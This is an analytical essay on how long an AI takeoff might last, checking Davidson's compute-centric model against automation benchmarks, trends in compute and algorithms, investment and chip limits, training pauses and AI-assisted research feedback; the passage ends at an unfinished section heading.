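AI systems score much lower on the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It consists of 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good. The Center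 for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this standard as what a paying client would accept.

When the benchmark came out, the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5% and GPT-5 scored 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. Eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 16.1%, about twice as much as the next model, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Some of the improvement came from the better supporting software that the Center for AI Safety used to run the newer models. Fable 5 completed about 39 of the 240 projects, and chance alone could move its score by about five points either way. The scores predate GPT-6 and Opus 5.5.

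METR measures AI models' *time horizons*, or how long a task they can handle, mostly on software tasks. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (the 50% horizon) and four times in five (the 80% horizon). The 80% horizon is several times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, the 50% horizon was about an hour and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

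METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The method therefore gives only a lower bound for the models that matter most here. It can't reliably distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200, though the difference may be large.

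### Why the tests disagree

A model that does well on 80% of professional tasks and one that completes 16% of freelance projects could be equally capable, because a project can involve many tasks. Suppose a project has eight steps, the AI gets each one right 80% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The AI then completes 0.8^8, or about 17%, of projects. This is only an illustration, since real steps aren't independent and an agent can sometimes notice and fix its mistakes, but it shows how much a score can depend on the size of the tasks being scored.

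The tests also cover different work. GDPval covers well-paid, mostly digital occupations, and its tasks involve producing the kinds of documents that language models are good at writing. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D modelling, video and audio work, which depends on judging how something looks or sounds. Software tasks like METR's suit current AI unusually well because a program can often check the answer. None of the three is a representative sample of cognitive work, and all of them leave out the thinking done in manual jobs, such as a plumber deciding what to do about a leak.

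But the tests leave out much of what makes jobs difficult. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole digital professions. Before the AI starts, someone has already worked out what the client wants, gathered the files and written the instructions, which is a good part of the work in many jobs.

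Davidson's definition counts tasks, including those that make up only part of a job, so AI could meet it without taking over whole professions. This makes the Remote Labor Index too strict in one respect, because a project scores nothing if the AI does nine-tenths of it well and fails at the rest. A firm might give the AI that nine-tenths and pay a person to do the remainder. The firm would also have up to a year to adapt its software and procedures, whereas the benchmark tests agents that nobody has adapted to a particular client.

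GDPval is also too lenient because a model can beat the expert on most tasks and still be unprofitable to use if a person has to check everything. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, the AI succeeds half the time, and the person redoes each failure from scratch. If checking takes one hour, the task takes an average of six hours of human work, which saves 40%. If checking takes six hours, the average is 11 hours, and the firm would be better off without AI. An AI that succeeds half the time could therefore readily automate a software task, where tests make checking quick, but be useless in an audit, where checking is slow.

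Averages over many tasks also hide this. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks that language models could in principle address. They found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, rather than suddenly mastering small groups of them. If so, the share of tasks AI can readily do depends heavily on how reliable firms need it to be. That share could stay low for years, then rise quickly as AI becomes reliable enough at many tasks at about the same time. Takeoff would then start later and might also be shorter.

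### What firms do with AI

Surveys of firms measure AI's current use and effects rather than its potential, and the numbers are modest. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds more activity among large companies. Of those with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

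Many large firms can also use AI while each uses only a little. More than half of the Fortune 500 each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for Anthropic over 12 months, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). That is about what it costs a company with tens of thousands of employees to employ one professional.

How much this counts against AI's capability depends on how long firms have had to use the models. If a model has been available for a year and firms that made a serious effort to use it earned nothing from it, the model probably couldn't readily do the tasks they tried. So this is reasonable evidence about the models of late 2025 but weak evidence about those of late 2026. It is weaker still where firms hardly tried, because Davidson's definition is about what firms could do if they made it a priority.

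### An estimate for late 2026

Nobody has measured the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, so any estimate must combine these measurements with guesses. For a low estimate, suppose AI costs a tenth as much as the labour it replaces and firms already use it for most of what it could readily do. The revenue table then gives a share of between 2% and 3%.

A high estimate based on GDPval assumes that half of cognitive work, by value, resembles the benchmark's tasks, that AI matches an expert on four-fifths of that half, and that firms could profitably hand over half of those tasks within a year. Multiplying the three gives 20%. Using the Remote Labor Index's 16% of projects instead, and again assuming that half of cognitive work is comparable, gives about 8%. A range of 2% to 20% seems reasonable, with the middle somewhere below 10%. The benchmark scores are firmer than the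 shares they are multiplied by, which are judgements. Halving any one of those shares halves the result.

Even the top of the range may not amount to 20%-AI, which requires enough computing power to replace everyone doing those tasks. Google is already adding capacity to keep up with demand for its cloud services, even though AI does only a small fraction of those tasks today. It is therefore more plausible that AI can *perform* a fifth of cognitive tasks than that it could *automate* them. 20%-AI probably hasn't arrived, though the evidence doesn't rule it out.

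If AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive work has arrived, a ten-year takeoff would finish at the end of 2036. Someone who expects full automation at the end of 2040 then expects a 14-year takeoff, and must either accept that AGI is very hard to develop or reject Davidson's claim that a takeoff of more than ten years requires this.

If AI is at 2%, its share must still grow tenfold before takeoff begins. Davidson used a growth rate from market research, with AI's economic value doubling every two years. At that rate, takeoff would begin around the middle of 2033, and the same forecast for 2040 would imply a takeoff of seven or eight years. If the share instead grew as fast as Anthropic's revenue did in the third quarter, it would grow tenfold in about 18 months. Takeoff would then begin in mid-2028 and last more than 12 years under the 2040 forecast, so even the low estimate of AI's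 current share doesn't guarantee a takeoff within ten years.

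## How fast money, chips and algorithms close the distance

The largest training runs would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) in under four years at the pace of the early 2020s, in about eight years at the pace Davidson assumed in 2023, and in about 13 years at a quarter of the early-2020s pace. These estimates exclude any help from AI in improving chips or algorithms, which would shorten all of them.

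### Why the growth rates add

Effective compute is spending times FLOP per dollar times the efficiency of the algorithms. Because these factors multiply, their growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs) adds. Suppose that in one year spending doubles (0.30 OOMs), FLOP per dollar rises by 50% (0.18) and algorithms become twice as efficient (0.30). Effective compute then grows by 0.78 OOMs, or sixfold. If spending stopped growing, the other two would still add 0.48 OOMs a year, as long as their growth doesn't depend on spending. Researchers disagree about how much it does.

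### Davidson's calculation

Davidson split spending on the largest training run into world spending on AI chips and the share of the world's AI computing that goes into that run. He guessed that world spending would double every three years, based on chip makers' recent revenue, how long chip factories take to build, and how fast countries have expanded munitions production in wartime. The share could grow faster, because the largest run used so little of the total. He thought it had room to grow by three or four orders of magnitude, and that this room would shrink to one or two by 2030.

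For chips and algorithms, he used past data to estimate how much progress research spending produces. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For algorithms, each doubling of cumulative spending had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Cumulative spending responds slowly to a jump in yearly spending. If yearly spending on chip research goes from growing 5% a year to growing 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth. In his calculation, FLOP per dollar therefore doubles every three years at first and faster later, while algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.2 years.

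Together these rates come to about 0.7 OOMs a year while the largest run takes a growing share of the world's chips, and about 0.4 once that share stops growing. (Davidson wrote that the share would triple each year, but his total fits the 72% annual growth he also gave.) He gets eight years for a four-OOM gap because the growing share covers the first OOM and the other three take 7.5 years at 0.4 OOMs a year.

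These rates apply only after what Davidson called "wake up", when investors and governments realise what AI could be worth. He guessed that this would happen once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. He assumed that annual growth in the labour and equipment going into chip research would then rise from 4% to 17%, and annual growth in the labour going into algorithms from 20% to 25%. Takeoff starts at 20% of tasks, so all of it happens after wake-up, at the faster rates. Davidson called his investment assumptions "hacky" because he chose the growth rates directly instead of working out what investors would gain from spending more.

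Money may also buy less progress than this. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson noted that new researchers can take years to become useful, especially in chip design, and that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress because some duplicate each other's work. His full simulation, which includes bottlenecks that the simple calculation leaves out, took about 12 years to cross the same four OOMs without any automation by AI. The human investment he assumed was therefore not enough by itself to keep takeoff under ten years, even with AGI needing only 1e36 FLOP.

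### What has happened since

Effective compute has grown faster than Davidson assumed:

| Factor | Davidson's calculation, OOMs per year | Recent record, OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 0.4, later 0.1 | 0.54 |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.1, rising to 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 0.13 | about 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7, later 0.4 | about 1.2 |

The first two figures in the right-hand column come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Their product is 5.2, close to Epoch's separate estimate that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% range of four to six).

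The figure for algorithms is less certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, suggests a gain of about 2-fold per year, based on evidence from different AI tasks. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty. Its estimates are higher than those of earlier studies but broadly consistent with them.

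These estimates measure different things. Some concern how much compute a model needs to predict text with a given accuracy, while others use benchmark scores, which also reflect what developers do to a model after its main training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single change, the switch to models that reason at length before answering, was worth as much as ten times more training compute, though such models cost much more to run.

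If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 1.2 OOMs. Ten years at that pace would cover 12 OOMs, so a takeoff of more than a decade would need a gap much wider than the eight OOMs Davidson considered plausible. Twofold algorithmic progress would give one OOM a year and sixfold about 1.5, so the result doesn't depend much on which estimate is right. Davidson's early rate was lower, at 0.7 OOMs a year, mostly because he deliberately assumed slower algorithmic progress than most measurements suggested.

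However, the recent figures for training compute are incomplete. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, but it has had little data on closed models since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates for five leading developers, but these cover each developer's total computing use, not the amount used for a single model.

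Hardware growth gives a rough check on how fast effective compute is growing. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with those due at OpenAI's Abilene data centre in 2026, which could train a model with about 4e27 FLOP. Over those four years, the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute would still grow by about one OOM (tenfold) a year.

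Investment has also jumped, whether or not AI can already automate 6% of tasks. When Davidson was writing, investment in AI software and hardware was tens of billions of dollars a year. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion for the year, almost 1% of world output. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $725 billion or so, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

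Early investment brings 20%-AI sooner, but it can make takeoff longer. Davidson assumed that the largest training run would take a growing share of the world's chips during takeoff. If developers raise that share as far as it can go before takeoff, they have to cross the whole gap at the slower rate. At 0.4 OOMs a year, four OOMs take ten years instead of eight.

### Limits on chips and power

The cost of the largest training run can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for a decade. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $276 trillion after ten years, more than twice what the world now produces in a year. The most serious objection to Davidson's claim is that the current pace, which would produce the 12 OOMs if it continued, can't last.

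Physical limits probably won't stop AI training runs from growing before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest run of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power on current trends, and that the United States is building enough capacity for runs of about 10 gigawatts. It also finds that chip production could allow runs 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, ten times what current growth requires. Both conclusions assume that investment continues. The chip estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts the largest run that chip production could allow at 9e29 FLOP, with a range from 1e29 to 5e30.

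Two sources of growth will run out sooner. The first is longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the time spent training a frontier model has grown 1.4-fold a year, and it argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

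The second is the share of the world's computing that leading developers can take. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock was tripling. If the two companies start at 20% and keep outgrowing the world's stock by that much, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their computing can grow little faster than the world's.

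The world's total AI computing power is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs has. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year (0.40 OOMs) since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Most of this growth comes from spending. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, spending has to rise about 68% a year to account for the rest. This fits the record of the largest cloud companies, which have been increasing their capital spending by roughly 70% a year. At that rate, annual spending of $1 trillion would reach $14 trillion in five years, more than a tenth of today's world output.

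Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers run out of room to expand, capital spending would have to more than double every year to keep their computing power growing fourfold annually. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even with flat spending, progress would continue, because developers would keep adding new and better chips to those already installed.

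Building at this scale also takes longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it takes roughly half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one or two years to build a data centre, and four or five to build an advanced chip factory from scratch. On average, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing at the time and was on course for $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch's adjustment for these delays moves that to about 2035. Spending would then grow by about 0.18 OOMs a year, and better chips would bring the total growth of computing to about 0.35 OOMs a year, half the recent rate for training runs.

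So far there is little sign of this slowdown. Epoch's projection started from spending that grew 2.2-fold a year, and OpenAI planned to spend three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Builders can also sometimes move much faster than usual, as when xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But Epoch expected developers to keep training runs growing for another year or two by using more of their existing chips for training, so the evidence to 2026 is only a weak test of its projection.

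### Money and slow adoption

Investors will pay for larger training runs only if they expect revenue to follow. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that frontier compute may stop growing exponentially if the revenue from larger models has a ceiling or grows too slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $131 billion a year, while AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion and uses up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies behind it. Much of that spending supports other products, such as the systems that choose advertisements and videos, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap, but it still shows how much of the investment depends on future sales.

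Slow adoption could therefore lengthen takeoff, even though Davidson measures takeoff by what AI could do. If firms need ten years to start using 20%-AI, its developers may be unable to pay for the next few OOMs. Epoch AI expects investors to be cautious in any case. Investors can pay for a tenfold increase in computing, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide whether to pay for another. This is much less risky than paying for a thousandfold increase at once. The longer data centres take to build, the longer investors must wait before each decision.

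Economic models that leave out such caution give very different results. According to Epoch, the model in *GATE* implies that it would be optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. But when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

Still, adoption doesn't have to be fast to support a lot of investment. If developers and cloud companies earned a tenth of the $10 trillion a year that 20%-AI could add to world output, their revenue would match all the AI capital spending of 2026. Investment would stop growing only if revenue stayed well below that level for years, even as the technology visibly improved.

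### Do better algorithms need more compute?

If spending slows, algorithms might keep improving threefold a year. That alone would provide 0.48 OOMs a year and close a four-OOM gap in a little over eight years. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that algorithmic progress might slow too.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from. They took a small language model, replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Even after adding improvements they knew only from other studies, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

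Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes using the transformer, the basis of today's language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to reach a fairly easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold advantage. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, again mostly at large scale. These two changes account for 88% of the gain they could explain, measured in orders of magnitude.

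They estimate total progress at about 2.1-fold a year for developers who kept increasing their compute. A developer who stayed at 1e16 FLOP, a tiny training run, might have gained only 20-fold over the whole period, less than chips improved. Limits on compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress too, because many gains appear only in larger runs and researchers working at small scale may never notice them.

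*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes an extreme version of this as a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms help in the usual way. Once A is larger, capability equals T², and further improvements add nothing until developers train with more compute. If compute then stops growing, so does capability.

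The evidence for a dependence this strong is limited. The largest models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than any current frontier model, so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used data from published models to look for improvements that grow with scale and judged their effect negligible. Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress with limited compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With a fixed amount of compute, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that help at that scale.

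Algorithms could depend on compute for another reason, which is that researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which experiments are the only input to research. In the long run,

growth of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute,

where λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If developers divide their compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of algorithms. The length of the tasks that AI can do then grows half as fast as well.

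Whitfill and colleagues applied this model to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows around 2028. Under that projection, AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. To check the model, they compared versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Task length rose roughly in line with compute on a logarithmic scale, as the model requires, though they didn't consider this decisive.

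The assumption that only experiments matter rules out any speed-up from AI systems that do research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes this assumption and concludes that there is a good chance that limited compute would not prevent AI from accelerating progress in algorithms. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* takes the opposite view because it gives more weight to shortages of experimental compute and real-world data, and predicts that current trends will slow down by default.

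### A long takeoff without hard AGI

If the share of world output spent on AI chips stops rising, spending on them grows with the economy, at about 3% a year. FLOP per dollar grows 49% a year, so compute grows by 0.19 OOMs a year, compared with 0.7 today. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, it falls from 0.48 to 0.13 OOMs a year, and effective compute grows by about 0.3 OOMs a year.

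At that speed, a gap of four OOMs takes 13 years to close. If 20%-AI needs 1e30 FLOP, AGI then needs 1e34. That is a hundred times less than Davidson's median and 10,000 times less than the 1e38 he associated with takeoffs of more than a decade. Takeoff would be long even though AGI was not very hard to develop. This requires both kinds of slowdown, because if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same gap would take only six years to close.

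When growth slows also matters. The table below assumes that the largest runs use 1e29 effective FLOP at the end of 2026, that this grows by 1.2 OOMs a year until the slowdown and 0.3 OOMs a year afterwards, and that the gap is four OOMs. It again leaves out help from AI.

| 20%-AI arrives at the end of | Takeoff if growth slows after 2027 | FLOP to train AGI | Takeoff if growth slows after 2030 | FLOP to train AGI |
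|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 years | 1e33 | 3 years | 1e33 |
| 2028 | 13 years | 3e34 | 7 years | 3e35 |
| 2030 | 13 years | 1e35 | 13 years | 6e37 |

If growth slows after 2027, takeoff lasts more than ten years in every row, and AGI never needs much more than 1e35 FLOP. If the current pace lasts until 2030, takeoff lasts that long only when 20%-AI arrives around the time of the slowdown. By then training runs have grown so much that AGI needs 6e37 FLOP, which is close to Davidson's threshold. So his conditional roughly holds if growth slows late, but not if it slows early.

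An early slowdown as deep as this is possible but seems unlikely. It would have to begin within about a year, while developers can still take a larger share of the world's chips and the largest companies are increasing their spending by 70% or more. A fall in investment could cause it, for example if revenue fell short of expectations and lenders withdrew. But spending growth would then have to stay low for most of the following decade, even as AI became able to do a fifth of all cognitive work.

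AI's contribution to research would also shorten the 13 years. Increasing the average speed by less than a third, from 0.31 to 0.40 OOMs a year, would bring takeoff back to ten years. Davidson expected AI to speed up progress about 2.5-fold over the whole of takeoff, so the slow-growth objection holds only if that estimate is far too high.

### Deliberate limits

People could also slow AI down on purpose, which Davidson's probabilities mostly leave out. Developers briefly paused some training in 2026. OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of such training until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a broader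 pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect the length of takeoff. At 1.2 OOMs a year, two weeks of growth is about 0.05 OOMs. If every developer stopped all work for two weeks each year, a takeoff of a little over three years would last less than two months longer. Extending it past ten years would require a complete halt of more than six and a half years, or a lasting cut in growth of about two-thirds. In Davidson's simple calculation, growth is slower and takeoff lasts eight years, so a halt of just over two years would be enough.

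If other work continues, a halt in training also delays AGI by less than the length of the halt. Chip makers keep producing chips, researchers keep improving algorithms, and the first training run after the halt can be much larger than the last one before it. A pause by one company doesn't slow the crossing speed much if its rivals carry on, because that speed depends on the largest run anywhere in the world.

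A permanent cap on the physical compute in any training run would slow takeoff more. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, crossing four OOMs would take only about eight years. If their efficiency doubled each year, it would take 13, and if algorithmic progress needs ever-larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, it could take much longer. A cap on training alone would let developers use their other chips for experiments, so to be sure of a slow takeoff, a government would probably have to limit the total supply of chips as well.

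## How partial automation could speed up AI research

In Davidson's full simulation, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) without any help from AI takes about 12 years, or about 13 if growth in chip spending and algorithms slows sharply. If AI did enough of the research to make progress 20% to 30% faster on average, both takeoffs would shorten to ten years.

### Two feedback loops

If researchers discover how to train a model with half the compute, the next large training run has twice the effective compute, and the resulting model can do some research tasks that earlier models couldn't. With AI doing those tasks, the next discovery comes sooner. We'll call this the *tasks loop*. If the discovery also reduces the compute needed to run models, a developer can run more copies on the chips it already has, and those copies do more of the work that AI could already handle. We'll call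 this the *copies loop*. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes both loops.

AI can also speed up its own development by helping design better chips, which make larger training runs and more copies affordable, and by adding to world output, which leaves more money to spend on chips. These routes are slower than improving algorithms, since developers can use a better algorithm on all their existing chips at once. Manufacturers have to produce new chips before anyone can use them, and sometimes that requires a new factory.

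The tasks loop can also speed up AI research without shortening takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers AI that improves at tasks with easily checked results, such as making code run faster, but much less at other work. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster, but the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do might hardly change.

### How much research AI adds

Suppose 100 people in a laboratory work on ten equally important tasks, ten people to a task. AI then learns to do five of the tasks, and does at least as much work on each as 20 people would. All 100 people can now work on the other five, 20 to a task. Every task gets at least twice as much work, so the laboratory produces at least twice as much research. In general, if AI does a fraction f of the tasks, research output is multiplied by at least 1/(1 − f).

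AI might do the work of 20,000 people on each of its tasks. But if it proposes thousands of experiments and 20 people have to decide which are worth running, most of the proposals go to waste. Davidson's model represents this problem with a number called rho (ρ):

output = [f × a^ρ + (1 − f) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the amount of AI work on each automated task and h is the amount of human work on each remaining task, both relative to what a task received before automation. Because people concentrate on fewer tasks, h = 1/(1 − f). If AI only matches this, so that a = h, output is also 1/(1 − f), the minimum. If the amount of AI work is unlimited, a^ρ shrinks to zero (since ρ is negative) and output reaches its maximum:

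maximum output = 1/(1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson chose ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, though he considered the evidence for this only weakly relevant. More negative values mean that the remaining human tasks hold research back more:

| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum output | Maximum if ρ = −0.5 | Maximum if ρ = −1 | Maximum if ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
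| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100 times | 32 times |

The copies loop raises *a*, so it can only move output towards the maximum for a given share of tasks. Raising that maximum requires the tasks loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another task-based model, has a separate parameter for each effect. One is how much a 1% improvement in technology adds to the research that AI does per unit of compute, and the other is how much it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. If a developer's human staff already can't keep up with its AI workers, doubling the number of AI workers would help little, but a model that takes over one of the remaining human tasks may help a lot.

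### When AI's contribution overtakes people's

Automation makes little difference at first. In a simpler version of the model, which leaves out some of the bottlenecks,

research input = L^(1 − f) × C^f,

where L is the number of human researchers and C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. The growth rate of research input is then (1 − f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C. So if AI does a tenth of the tasks, a doubling of C raises research input by only 7%.

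Davidson expected human research on algorithms to grow by 25% a year once investors took AI seriously, and effective compute by about 100%. AI's contribution is the share of tasks it does multiplied by the growth in effective compute, so it passes the human contribution when AI does a quarter of the tasks. Davidson thought about 35% was more realistic once the model included bottlenecks. Equipment does about 30% of chip research, which reduces AI's contribution, but he also expected human investment there to grow more slowly, at 17%, so the threshold is nearly the same as in the simple calculation for algorithms. For spending on chips, AI's contribution passes the human one when AI does about 45% of the tasks.

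These thresholds depend on how fast developers hire. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the staff of leading developers has been growing by a factor of two to three a year, much faster than Davidson assumed. If staff grows 2.5-fold and effective compute tenfold, the threshold for algorithms is about 40% by the same comparison. Total progress is then faster, but more of it comes from people.

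So when takeoff begins, with AI able to do 20% of cognitive work, the feedback may still be weak. It may also be well under way, because Davidson thought research on algorithms and chips would be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. He suggested that AI might already do 40% of this research by then.

By the end of takeoff, AI contributes far more to AI research than people do. Davidson imagined a developer that trains AGI with 1e32 FLOP and uses a tenth of its training chips to run AI researchers, which would be enough for about 100 million of them. He guessed that doubling the efficiency of algorithms would by then take four million researcher-years, a hundred times more than when he was writing. The AI researchers could still do that much work in under a month if they didn't have to wait for experiments.

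### Returns to research

Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so doubling the amount of research doesn't permanently double the speed of progress. Davidson measured this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

Suppose 1,000 AI copies do all the research on algorithms and take a year to double cumulative research. If r is 1, algorithms become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run 2,000 copies. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, which twice as many copies finish in another year, so progress continues at a steady rate. If r is greater than 1, the chips can run more than 2,000 copies, the next doubling takes less than a year, and progress accelerates without any more chips. If r is less than 1, progress slows.

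That example assumes full automation. If AI does only a fraction f of the research tasks, doubling the number of AI copies multiplies research input by 2^f. With staff and chips held fixed, progress then accelerates only if r × f is greater than 1. If returns r are 1.25, AI would have to do more than 80% of the research, and if they are 2.5, more than 40%. So for much of takeoff, AI would probably add to progress that still depended on more people and more chips. The fraction f would also be rising during this time, which would speed up research further.

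Davidson started from image recognition, where efficiency had grown by 52% a year and research spending by 20%, a ratio of about 2.5. He halved this to 1.25 because image recognition researchers can quickly tell whether an idea works, and AGI researchers may not be able to. His simulations allowed values from 0.8 to 5.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reviewed ways of measuring these returns and applied them to several kinds of software. The field with the best data, computer chess, gave 0.825. The 90% ranges for the others were wide:

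| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as SAT problems | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 0.2 to 3.1 |

*Estimating Idea Production* also warns that dividing one growth rate by another, as Davidson did, probably overstates the returns in computer chess by a lot. If the same is true of image recognition, his halving may have unintentionally corrected for this error. *GATE*, which draws on the same research, also uses 1.25. It differs in how quickly extra research pays off, because doubling research input in its model at first speeds up progress by only about a third.

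*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the returns to research effort in modern AI are about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it have both been tripling every year. Other estimates it lists put frontier algorithmic progress at 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would make the returns 0.8 to 2.1. Research effort here includes computing for experiments, so the returns to extra researchers alone would be lower.

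The paper then estimates how much improvements in AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. It measures AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, that increase would also have to double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and notes that it has been rising.

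At 9%, the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration, but it could still speed up progress a lot. Each gain in ability leads to another about 0.6 times as large, and so on. If people and chips kept contributing as before, effective compute would eventually grow about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI's help. That is close to the overall speed-up of about 2.5 times in Davidson's simulations, though the agreement may be a coincidence. The 2.4 estimate also depends on engineers being right about how much AI helps them.

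### Could the remaining human tasks hold research back?

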